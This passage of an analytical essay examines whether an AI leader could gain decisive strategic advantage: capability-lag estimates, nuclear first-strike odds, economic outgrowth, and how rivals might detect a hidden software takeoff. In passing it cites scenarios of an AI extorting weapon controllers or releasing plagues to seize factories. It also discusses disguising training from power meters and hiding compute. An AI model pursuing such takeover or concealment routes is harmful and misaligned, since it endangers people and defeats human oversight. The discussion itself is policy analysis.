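Secrecy protects a lead but costs money. A company that keeps its best models to itself prevents rivals from distilling them but gives up the income from selling them, while a competitor that sells its models can spend the income on more chips. Kokotajlo noted that hoarding can leave a project poorer than its rivals, but also that being the known leader attracts talent and investment, and that big companies can lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. A government can avoid most of the cost of secrecy by funding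 a project from taxes, which is one reason a state might hold a lead longer than a company could.

AI could also reduce leaks by replacing researchers. When hundreds of researchers know how a training method works, any of them can talk, take a bribe or change jobs. If AI systems do most of the research, only a few people may need to know, and rivals would lose a source of both ideas and warning. Secrets have historically spread roughly as fast as the people who knew them moved, and automating research could break that pattern. But better AI will also help spies, and in 2019 Kokotajlo was unsure whether new technology would make leaking easier or harder.

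### Leads in late 2026

The top American laboratories have only short leads over each other. Since March 2023, record-holders on Epoch AI's index have kept their place for three or four months on average. Some lost it much sooner. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat OpenAI's record by two points at the end of March 2025, and OpenAI took it back 16 days later. Two points is about seven weeks of progress at the trend rate, and the margins of error overlap. Claude Fable 5.2's five-month jump ahead of the trend line is not a five-month lead over the next laboratory, because a rival can be ahead of the trend too.

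The gap between American and Chinese developers is longer. Every record-holder since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. To measure the lag, testers usually find the American model that a Chinese one matches and count the months between their release dates. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) did this for DeepSeek V4 Pro, and its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a later model. Britain's AI Security Institute tested both models on hacking tasks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, made a looser estimate when Kimi K3 came out.

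| Source | Chinese models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best since 2023 | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 overall, 4 in cyber |
| AISI | Both of these, cyber only | 4 to 7 |
| Interconnects | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 3 to 5 |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months in cyber through most of 2025, so the lag there seems to have shrunk. When Kimi K3 appeared, Axios suggested in *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) that the eight-month lead might have collapsed. By October its successor, K3.1 Pro, ranked fourth on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, three points behind the best American model, according to 박 (2026) in *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*, a report in a South Korean technology newspaper. A month later, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under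 threat as models may fall behind* that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation could widen the lag to as much as nine months. A range of three to nine months fits most of this evidence, and nobody has a good basis for a single number.

The choice of test explains much of the disagreement. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected, V4 Pro was about two months behind, while CAISI estimated eight. *How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models trailing by 4 to 6 months on public tests and by 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a test they have seen, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth.

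Gaps in percent are even harder to interpret. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the performance gap at about 3 percent, close to the 2.7 percent Stanford's AI Index had reported in April. But scores bunch together when models answer almost every question on a test correctly. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview both scored about 99 percent on one set of mathematics problems. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent.

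A lead of eight months can produce a large gap in some skills. On the scale CAISI used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek's model, so its odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as good. These odds had been doubling roughly every two months at the American frontier. The odds of solving a test question are not, however, a measure of national power.

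All these lags measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's current level. The follower will take that long to reach the leader's current level only if it progresses as fast as the leader did. If China's developers lost access to chips and to American models' answers, a six-month lag could mean they need a year or more to get to where the leader is now.

Most of the comparisons also leave out models that the public can't use. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations when it announced the model in April. On a test of writing working attacks on a web browser's code, CAISI scored Mythos Preview at 57 percent, the best generally available model at 41 and GLM-5.2 at 21. A comparison of only the generally available models would miss nearly half of the gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.2.

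Unreleased models can make the true lead longer or shorter than the public one, depending on how long each side holds its models back:

true lead = public lag + leader's holding time − follower's holding time

If the public lag is seven months, and the leader keeps a new model in-house for three months and the follower for one, the true lead is nine months. The extra two months would hardly matter if capability doubled every year, but if it doubled every month, they would make the gap four times as wide as outsiders thought.

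## How large a gap the leader would need

A leader that is a thousand times as capable as its rival on some scale of AI ability still has to turn that ability into power. Against a country without nuclear weapons, better drones, targeting and hacking might be enough. But the United States, Russia and China can each destroy an enemy's cities, and nobody dominates the world while rivals can do that. Govind Pimpale therefore holds in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a state has a decisive strategic advantage once it can disable every other state's nuclear arsenal at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage in return.

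The leader might achieve this directly, by using AI to find the weapons, block the orders to fire them or shoot them down. It might also achieve it through wealth, by growing its economy until the rest of the world's is tiny by comparison.

### Why nuclear weapons set a high bar

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon argues that AI is unlikely to take any state past that threshold. He means this to cover everything from today's systems to superintelligence.

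He starts from the fact that nuclear weapons let a state destroy an enemy's cities without defeating its army first. Before 1945, a country's safety depended on the size of its forces, which in turn depended on its population, economy and allies. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 2 percent of China's, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. The United States has thousands more warheads and still can't depose the regime or make it stop building bombs.

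A leader that AI has made vastly richer, or whose drone swarms win every battle, still can't safely seize a nuclear-armed rival's capital. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by running a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can keep bidding, and it may well win if it cares more about the outcome. This makes it hard to found a singleton by force, because few governments care about anything more than their own survival. Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, likewise argue that deterring a rival is fundamentally different from compelling it to obey, and that nuclear superiority does not enable a state to compel.

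The leader would need either a nearly perfect defence to escape this or a disarming first strike, which destroys a rival's weapons before the rival can use them. The strike would have to hit submarines, truck-mounted missiles, bombers and buried stores at almost the same moment. Thousands of pieces of hardware and software would have to work together, and nobody can rehearse the operation against the real target. Simulations can help, but they rest on assumptions that only the attack would test. Fearon therefore doubts that even a superintelligence could give its owner a reliable estimate of the chance of success.

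The defender can also make the attacker's job harder, often without advanced AI. It can build decoys and put an *air gap* around its command systems, which means physically disconnecting them from outside networks. A general can pick a launch site by tossing a coin in private, and an attacker without information about the toss can't predict the result, however intelligent it is. If missile defences become very good, a state can deliver its bombs in other ways. Russia has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, partly because of American missile defence. A state could also smuggle small nuclear devices into the leader's cities in advance, much as drugs are smuggled.

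Fearon's strongest point is that nobody could be confident beforehand that a first strike would work, though he doesn't prove that it would fail. That uncertainty should deter a cautious government, but it might not deter an AI that is willing to gamble or a government that expects to be attacked within hours. Fearon thinks a first strike is more likely to come from mutual fear in a crisis than from cold calculation.

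### Finding what the rival has hidden

RAND researcher Edward Geist goes further in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), arguing that no computer can be counted on to lift the fog of war. Lin's *More Data Is Not the Answer* (2025) explains Geist's two reasons.

One problem is that the attacker's data may be false. A sensor that seems to have detected a submarine may have detected a loudspeaker playing a recording of one. To decide which signals to ignore, the attacker needs a theory of how the enemy deceives, and any data it could use to test that theory may be deceptive too.

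Geist's other reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much computing a problem requires. Many different arrangements of an enemy's forces could produce the same sensor readings. More sensors rule out some of these arrangements, but the work of combining the readings can grow faster than the computing power available. A calculation that would eventually find every launcher may therefore take too long to be of military use.

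Lin admires the book but points out two limits to the complexity argument. It applies to the worst possible case, and real battlefields may be easier. A computer can also often find a nearly optimal answer with far less work than the best one, and that would be good enough for most military purposes. A disarming strike is an exception, because a nearly correct map of the enemy's submarines leaves some of them off. The defender can also try to create the worst case through deception. Geist thinks AI may help with deception more than with detection, and so act as a "fog of war machine", a phrase quoted in Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

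Some nuclear weapons are much easier to find than others. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, compared them on the 80,000 Hours podcast in November 2025. Submarines are the hardest to find, because seawater blocks radar, the oceans are getting noisier, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. Each can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one submarine could ruin the attack. Missiles on trucks are easier to find, because AI is already good at picking out vehicles in satellite images and could shrink the area an attacker has to search by orders of magnitude. The defender can respond by hanging nets over roads, building dummy trucks or driving the real ones faster.

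The Cold War shows that such advantages can come and go. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was at times quite good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Winter-Levy says the tracking was never good enough for a disarming strike.

### Why 95 percent is not enough

Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed them, writes in her summary that even a 95 percent effective first strike would not change the stakes. Suppose a rival has 200 warheads and the attack disables each one independently with probability 0.95. On average, 200 × 0.05 = 10 warheads survive. The chance that none survives is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 29,000.

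| Chance of disabling each warhead | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 | 1 in 29,000 |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

An attacker that wants a 98 percent chance of escaping retaliation must therefore miss no more than about one warhead in ten thousand. It would also have to deal with every other nuclear power, and an attack on one would alert the rest.

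The fates of real warheads are correlated, which greatly changes the odds. If the same 200 warheads sit on ten submarines, 20 on each, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of sinking each submarine, the average number of survivors is still ten. But the attacker has a 60 percent chance of destroying everything and a 40 percent chance of leaving at least 20 warheads. In the extreme case, a single cyberattack has a 95 percent chance of disabling the entire arsenal and a 5 percent chance of leaving all 200 warheads ready to fire. An attacker that can target a single point of failure can therefore have a much better chance of complete success, but many more warheads survive if the attack fails.

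How many surviving enemy weapons a leader would accept is a political question. According to Winter-Levy, most academics who study deterrence think that destroying 90 percent of Russia's or China's weapons would mean little, since the remaining 10 percent could still devastate the United States. He contrasts this with the American government's long-held view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20, and that a credible ability to limit the damage makes its threats more believable. A leader that shares the government's view might act with a smaller capability gap, and rivals can't be sure which view it holds.

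### How the bar could fall

Perhaps the most obvious reply to Fearon is that a superintelligence may find means that nobody has listed, just as a strategist in 1900 would not have listed nuclear weapons among future threats. Fearon compares this argument to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If we let AI do anything that physics permits, he says, we can imagine endless threats with no possible defence. He is right that a government can't use such an argument to decide what to build. But a leader would not need to find any submarines to extort the people who control the weapons, and Fearon concedes that he has no answer to an AI that can extort or brainwash them.

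The necessary gap could also be small if it is in a crucial ability. Sotala argues in *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* that a decisive advantage depends on whether the leader's offence beats its rivals' defence in such an ability. In his example, an AI that is only moderately good at production releases deadly plagues and then takes over abandoned factories. It would still need to be able to rebuild afterwards, and nuclear retaliation could hit the power stations and data centres it relies on.

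Sotala's argument implies that an AI that cares about people alive today needs a larger advantage before it can act than one that doesn't, because it has to avoid killing large numbers of them and so needs subtler methods and greater ability. This is a problem for anyone who hopes for a protective singleton.

Command networks may be more vulnerable than the weapons. Winter-Levy considers cyberattacks on these networks the most plausible way for AI to undermine deterrence, and the hardest to assess. The American network has more than 150 systems, and some probably have undiscovered flaws. An attack that delayed orders for a few hours could give the attacker time to hunt down mobile launchers.

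But states have prepared for the loss of their command networks. Some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the crew to retaliate if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to trigger retaliation if its leaders were killed. An attacker also can't test its malware on the real network without risking war. Fearon adds that the damage to the network would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government.

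A leader might also have time to build what it lacks. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues this using the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares the cost of a weapon with the cost of neutralising it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender runs out of money first. But if AI lets the leader build interceptors for $100,000 while its rival still pays $1 million for a missile, the leader has the advantage. Pimpale expects AI to cut costs about tenfold by the mid-2030s. The leader could then afford radar satellites to spot submarines by their wakes, underwater drones to follow them and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

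Even imperfect missile defense would matter after a first strike. If interceptors stopped 90 percent of the ten surviving warheads in the earlier example, one would get through on average, and the chance that none did would rise from 1 in 29,000 to 37 percent. The rival could lower that chance to 13 percent by doubling its arsenal to 400 warheads, but Pimpale argues that this would cost the rival more than responding would cost the leader.

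Pimpale's own figures make the tenfold saving look optimistic. At two American rocket companies, research and office work account for between half and 70 percent of spending. If AI did all of that for nothing, costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. To reach a tenfold saving, materials, components, technicians and factory engineers would also have to become 70 to 80 percent cheaper. Pimpale thinks component prices could fall a long way. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost a few thousand. Such a fall is plausible for specialised electronics, but the leader would still have to manufacture, launch and test the whole system. Missile defence also starts from a very poor position. Winter-Levy mentions a possible American system that would cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's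 missiles, but not Russia's.

### Outgrowing the world

Tom Davidson asks in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) whether a leader could gain a decisive advantage without attacking anyone. He sets aside the possibility that other countries would use force to stop the leader.

At present, countries that grow at the same rate keep the same shares of world output. Davidson thinks that could change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do almost any work a person can. Output could then pay for more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output, and growth could accelerate. Most economists don't expect this. In his model, each country's output follows

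Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. This is a curve with a vertical asymptote, and a country with a larger Y₀ reaches it sooner. As with two AI projects on such a curve, the ratio between them keeps rising. A leader that starts with twice the follower's output has 11 times as much when it is 90 percent of the way to its asymptote.

A modest lead in today's economy could become very large if growth accelerated. At 3 percent growth, a country whose output is 50 percent larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. Forethought calculates that if both economies later double every two years and the leader is still 14 years ahead, it is ahead by seven doublings, which makes it 128 times as large.

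Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade with each other grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output. If the rest of the world formed a trading bloc with equally good AI, the bloc would outgrow the United States. Davidson concludes that a country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else.

He thinks the leader in AI could get there. Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the industrial revolution. American output is now one third of everyone else's combined, so if it grew eightfold relative to theirs, the ratio would be 8 to 3, and the United States would produce a little over 70 percent of world output. The same calculation gives China two thirds. Britain's rise shows that a technological leader can greatly increase its share of world output, but Britain started from a small share and never came near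 half. It may be harder for an economy that already produces a quarter of the world's output to grow eightfold without the rest of the world's materials and factories.

No country is self-sufficient, either. An American government that cut off trade would lose access to the Dutch machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that if everyone's output fell by a factor of three, a country that had produced more than half of world output before could still do so afterward. The country would also recover quickly if growth were fast. It would regain its old output in about 19 months if output doubled every year, and in about seven weeks if it doubled every month. A country that could withstand a loss of trade could threaten to cut it off to get a better deal, or it could decouple gradually.

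Davidson takes diffusion more seriously than any other objection. Followers can copy what the leader has to discover, and American companies would compete to sell them the products. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so he expects American AI to eventually show, for example, German workers how to build robots in German factories. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that make the United States richer. He thinks that would take an unusually united effort, perhaps by a small group that had seized power or by an American-led bloc determined to outgrow authoritarian states.

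Kokotajlo disagrees in the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, repeating his 2019 argument that ideas leak at human speed. He expects copies of a much faster leader's products to be obsolete before they are finished. Davidson answers that other countries would have AI too, so copying would speed up. They agree that a lot depends on how good the followers' AI is. Davidson accepts that in a very fast software explosion, a six-month lead could be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. But he adds that the followers will catch up when software progress runs out, and that they can compete in building factories and robots if that build-up still has years to go.

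Success might also set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can shut out the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later shut out the remaining 25, so everyone might prefer never to start. Davidson finds this objection fairly easy to answer, because a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could stop part of the country from breaking away.

One company could attempt the same thing, but it would have to grow extremely fast. Davidson imagines a company with $1 trillion of machines and buildings that has nine months to overtake the rest of the world's $400 trillion. The company's machines and buildings would have to double every month. He originally guessed that they would double about once a year after AGI, so overtaking the rest of the world would take almost nine years. He now thinks faster doubling is more plausible but would still bet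 against the company.

Wealth alone would not give the leader control over nuclear-armed states. In the same comments, Winter-Levy points out that the United States cannot dominate Russia even though its economy is already 15 times as large. Davidson acknowledges that his essay overlooked this, but replies that a huge economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably remove the rival's second-strike capability at some point. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* describes a similar sequence, in which a lead in AI becomes an industrial advantage and eventually a military one. Outgrowing the world is therefore mainly a way to fund the military advantage the leader would need, although it could also let the leader claim most of the energy and materials in space.

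### What the bar means for speed and lead

In both cases, the leader probably has to build a lot of hardware. Suppose it needs three years to build its satellites, drones and interceptors, and its rival is six months behind in software. For the last two and a half of those years, the rival has AI at least as good as the leader had when it started building, and can use it to design decoys and new ways to deliver a bomb. If the leader's AI instead cuts construction time to four months, the leader finishes two months before the rival has AI that good. The length of a lead matters only relative to the time it takes to build what the leader needs, and a fast software takeoff shortens that time only if it also speeds up factories.

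Economic dominance would probably leave a leader exposed for longer. To go from a quarter of world output to half, a country has to triple its output relative to the rest of the world's. To go from a quarter to 90 percent, it has to increase its relative output 27 times, which takes nearly five doublings. If its economy doubles every year, that takes almost five years, even if the rest of the world doesn't grow or interfere.

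Quiet consolidation therefore depends on a shortcut that needs little construction, such as a flaw in a command network or a weapon nobody foresaw. Winter-Levy thinks a fast takeoff could create dangerous periods if AI improves faster than states can protect their weapons, but he expects testing, military planning and political doubt to slow the leader even then. Without a shortcut, a leader could be months ahead in software, with by far the best AI in the world, and still be vulnerable to nuclear attack for years.

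## What rivals can see, and when

A leader that needs months or years to make itself safe from attack has to keep its rivals from recognising the danger for that long. Rivals can look for signs at every stage, from the chips a project buys to the weapons it makes possible. Most early signs show what goes into the project, while evidence of what its AI can do usually comes later, or only through spies.

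### Chips, power and data centres

Large data centres are very hard to hide. The H100 is an Nvidia chip that researchers often use as a unit of computing power, and 100,000 of them draw about 130 megawatts, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). A site with several times as many chips uses as much power as a small city. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), such sites give off distinctive heat and need transmission lines that show up even in public satellite images.

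Outsiders can estimate a data centre's power, computing capacity and cost by combining satellite images with building permits and company documents, as Epoch AI's researchers do in its *Methodology*. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* describes how they used land-use maps, permits for gas turbines and pictures of the cooling equipment to do this for a Meta data centre that partly consists of weatherproof tents.

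Smaller sites are harder to detect from space. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) say that a site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and fits into a building of about 2,000 square metres, but needs large cooling equipment that is rare on buildings that small. A site with 1,000 chips can use the kind of chiller found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit into a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. One image classifier they cite found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below. Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if its owner were actively hiding it.

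Sales records can help rivals find chips that satellites miss. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for. That number is a rough, and high, upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A state could also split a training run between many small sites. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers financial and procurement intelligence well suited to uncovering this, but finds that no single tool would defeat a determined state.

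Rivals can see a project's chips and buildings early, often while a site is still under construction, but the project can get more or less out of them than outsiders expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 after spending much less on it than American companies spent on comparable models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said R1 had surprised them. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) uses this case to argue that better algorithms and more efficient use of data can matter as much as chips.

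A power meter could at least show what the chips are doing. During training, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so the site's power use rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Answering users' questions produces no such rhythm. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter outside the operator's control and detected at least 96 percent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but they still detected at least 87 percent of the disguised runs by watching for a full day. In small-scale tests, the disguise also made training take roughly two to nearly four times as much computing.

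These results come from simulated data, and someone would have to attach the meter to the rival's power supply. Even then, the meter would show only that training is happening, not how capable the model is.

### Results, products and spies

Published results and benchmark scores measure capability, but only for models that a developer has already chosen to show. Products are better evidence, since rivals can test them without trusting the developer's figures. A leader can delay publications and product releases, or stop publishing altogether, though its silence may itself be evidence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing research on nuclear fission, and warned Stalin that the Allies were probably working on a bomb.

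Spies can learn about a model before its release, and perhaps while it is still in training. Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, concluded that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American laboratory, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. The claim rests on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers and hackers, among others, so it is hard to check. But states do have the means to spy on laboratories. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* describes state espionage organisations with a thousand or more staff, which can recruit agents inside a company while their hackers attack it from outside.

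American spies probably have a harder job than Chinese spies. AI Frontiers points out that leading Chinese companies have close ties to a government that can watch their staff with few legal limits. Openly released Chinese models make up for some of this, but a Chinese company that had pulled ahead could stop releasing them. A Chinese lead might therefore be harder to spot than an American one. Either side could also plant false reports that understate its progress.

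Military preparations come last and are the most direct sign of danger. Nobody could put tens of thousands of interceptors into orbit unseen. But if the leader finds a shortcut, such as a flaw in a rival's command network, there may be nothing for rivals to see. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, note that military science used to require many people and huge investments, so other states had some idea of what was going on. They warn that advances made by AI in a small data centre may be "essentially impossible" to see from outside.

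| Sign | What it tracks | When rivals can see it |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, power and data centres | Inputs | Early, often during construction |
| Published results and scores | Capability the developer chooses to show | When the developer publishes |
| Products | Capability that rivals can test | On release, if there is one |
| Espionage | Capability, methods and plans | Possibly during training, but unreliably |
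| Military preparations | What the leader does with its capability | Late, once it is building or testing weapons |

### The hardest case to see

A takeoff driven by software alone would produce almost none of the early signs. The company would already have the chips and power it needed, in data centres that rivals already knew about. If it moved half its chips from serving customers to running AI researchers, the site would look the same from space and might use about the same amount of power. A meter might detect training, but everyone would expect training there. Customers might notice slower service or higher prices, but a chip shortage could also explain those.

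Better software also makes the physical signs less useful. If an improvement lets a project do the same work with a tenth of the chips, a job that took 100,000 chips takes 10,000, which is around the limit of what satellites reliably detect. Another tenfold improvement cuts that to 1,000, in a building that could pass for an ordinary office. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as dangerous AI needs less computing, finding hidden sites is the first part of enforcing an AI agreement to become unworkable. Followers can also hide their attempts to catch up this way.

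Even so, rivals could probably notice a software takeoff before it was over. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), expects a takeoff lasting months to years to give China time to see what is happening, especially in the early stages as a laboratory automates more of its research. A sudden algorithmic breakthrough could still catch China off guard, though such a breakthrough would surprise him after years of fairly steady progress. China may miss most of a software takeoff if it can learn only from satellites and products, but with a source inside the laboratory it may learn of each new model within weeks.

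### What laboratories hold back

Laboratories don't always release their strongest models. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. In CAISI's tests, it was clearly better at attacking a web browser's code than the best generally available model.

Rivals at least knew that Mythos Preview existed. If a laboratory kept a model entirely to itself, outsiders without a spy would depend on whatever results it chose to publish. If it published a mathematical proof that the model had found, a rival government could learn that the model was capable of original research, but not how long the model had existed or what else it could do. A laboratory that discovered a new way to break into military networks would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.

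The US government now sees some models before the public does. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an executive order signed on June 2, 2026 directs national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may volunteer an unreleased model for review, and the order calls for access up to 30 days before release. Within weeks, the government had used the system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

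The government reportedly finished the detailed rules in early August but declined to publish them, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. In October, outsiders still didn't know, among other things, which models the rules cover or whether the rules prevent companies from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*.

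Such a review lets Washington see a model before Beijing does, but it may miss a quiet takeoff. A company that uses a model only for its own research has no release date to trigger the review. A test of hacking ability also doesn't measure how much of the company's research is done by AI, which is the more important warning sign. Washington could therefore know almost as little as a foreign rival about a company that wanted to get ahead in secret.

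### Noticing, understanding and deciding

A rival has to notice the leader's progress, understand what it implies and get its government to decide on a response. A government can manage one of these steps and fail at the next, though people often treat them as a single step.

Delaney expects China to be good at noticing advances in American AI, because it has capable spies and American laboratories are poorly protected. But he thinks it is far harder to predict the effects of an unprecedented technology than to track its development. A spy might correctly report that AI now does most of a laboratory's research, but officials in Beijing would still have to work out whether that means better chatbots next year or the loss of their nuclear deterrent.

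They may also doubt that the technology will get that far. Delaney finds that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States seem sceptical that large language models can lead to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, China could be working on a different approach when the American one succeeds. He estimates a roughly 70 percent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. That leaves a substantial chance that China will see American progress without recognising the threat to its power.

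American officials have similar trouble. Pruet and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, interviewed senior national security figures. One said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap." Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, described decision-makers torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Pruet and colleagues suspect that this uncertainty has led to inaction and a "false stability" that could end once governments make up their minds.

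Even a government that understands the danger has to rely on incomplete evidence, usually without a clear red line for when to act. It can respond to a threat that isn't there or miss one that is. In a hypothetical from AI Frontiers, the United States sees China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistakes this for a dash to superintelligence. The RAND researcher Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends less on how fast AI is advancing than on what leaders believe about it.

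False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose one in twenty large AI build-ups is a real bid for dominance, and analysts flag 90 percent of the real bids and 10 percent of the ordinary build-ups. Out of 1,000 build-ups, they would flag 45 of the 50 real bids and 95 of the 950 ordinary ones, so only about a third of the alarms would be right. A careful government would want confirmation before doing anything drastic, and getting it takes time.

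How much these delays matter depends on how long the leader needs. A rival government might take two months to notice a takeoff, four more to understand it and three more to decide how to respond. If the leader finds a shortcut and gains a decisive advantage after eight months, the rival will have understood the takeoff only two months earlier, and it will decide a month too late. If the leader first has to spend three years building satellites and interceptors, the same government will decide with 27 months to spare.

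The delays can also shrink suddenly. Delaney notes that accepted strategic ideas can change quickly, and that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s. One frightening public demonstration could persuade a government that years of intelligence reports had failed to convince. A leader that wants to consolidate quietly therefore has to keep its secrets and avoid alarming people.

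### Would fast, visible progress be safer?

If rivals are likely to misread what they see, a long takeoff gives them more time to make a dangerous mistake. The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the ambiguous period before AGI arrives is the most dangerous, and that moving through it quickly and visibly could be safer than prolonging it.

Kreps starts from the *security dilemma*, in which one state's efforts to protect itself make others feel less safe because they can't tell defence from preparation for attack. AI makes this worse, since there are no missiles to count and much of the progress is hidden in code, data and private computing clusters. She compares the present with the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She also hopes AGI would help by simulating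 crises and showing leaders how a rival might interpret their next move.

Her argument depends on progress being visible as well as fast. She assumes that governments can follow each other's benchmark results and the scale of their training runs, and she accepts that a state could lose out by disclosing its progress while its rival hides its own. She also assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so the ambiguous period she wants to shorten is long.

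Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies used to hold back finished models for months, he writes, but outside testers now often get only days or weeks. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up hotlines, whereas AI could change the strategic situation within weeks or months. He worries about a "flash war", in which automated systems react to each other so quickly that they do great harm before people can intervene. He also fears that a state would strike on incomplete information if it believed its nuclear deterrent was about to fail.

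A simple calculation shows where Kreps and Brundage differ. If an ambiguous period lasts ten years and carries a 2 percent risk of war each year, the total risk is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18 percent. If faster progress shortens the period to one year, the total risk falls only when the risk in that year is below 18 percent, about nine times the old annual rate. Kreps's case requires the annual risk to rise by a smaller factor than the period shrinks, and Brundage gives reasons to expect that it could rise a great deal. Nobody has measured how much the annual risk would rise or how much the period would shrink.

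The evidence from 2026 complicates Kreps's argument, because faster progress has not made everything easier to see. Anthropic redacted key parts of METR's evidence, laboratories hold back some strong models, and the US government has kept its review rules secret. But competition can make progress more visible, because rivals see a model sooner when a company rushes it out after a few days of testing. A company with a comfortable lead can wait, so a wide lead may be harder to observe than a close race.

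Better evidence would come from tracking how long laboratories keep models internal and how much they disclose as progress speeds up. Falling disclosure would support Brundage. Governments could also compare their past estimates of rivals' AI with what they later learned. If their errors shrink as systems become more powerful, Kreps's hope for quick clarity looks more realistic. The early Cold War can't settle the matter, because the weapons were changing fast and both sides were guessing about them.

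Even accurate information might not prevent a war, since a rival that sees it is about to be overtaken could have a stronger motive to start one.

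## Why a rival that expects to be overtaken may attack first

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that agree on how a war would probably end should do better by settling on similar terms without fighting. Suppose two states dispute land worth 100, the stronger one has a 70 percent chance of winning all of it, and each would lose 10 by fighting. War is then worth 60 to the stronger state and 20 to the weaker, and both would do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80.

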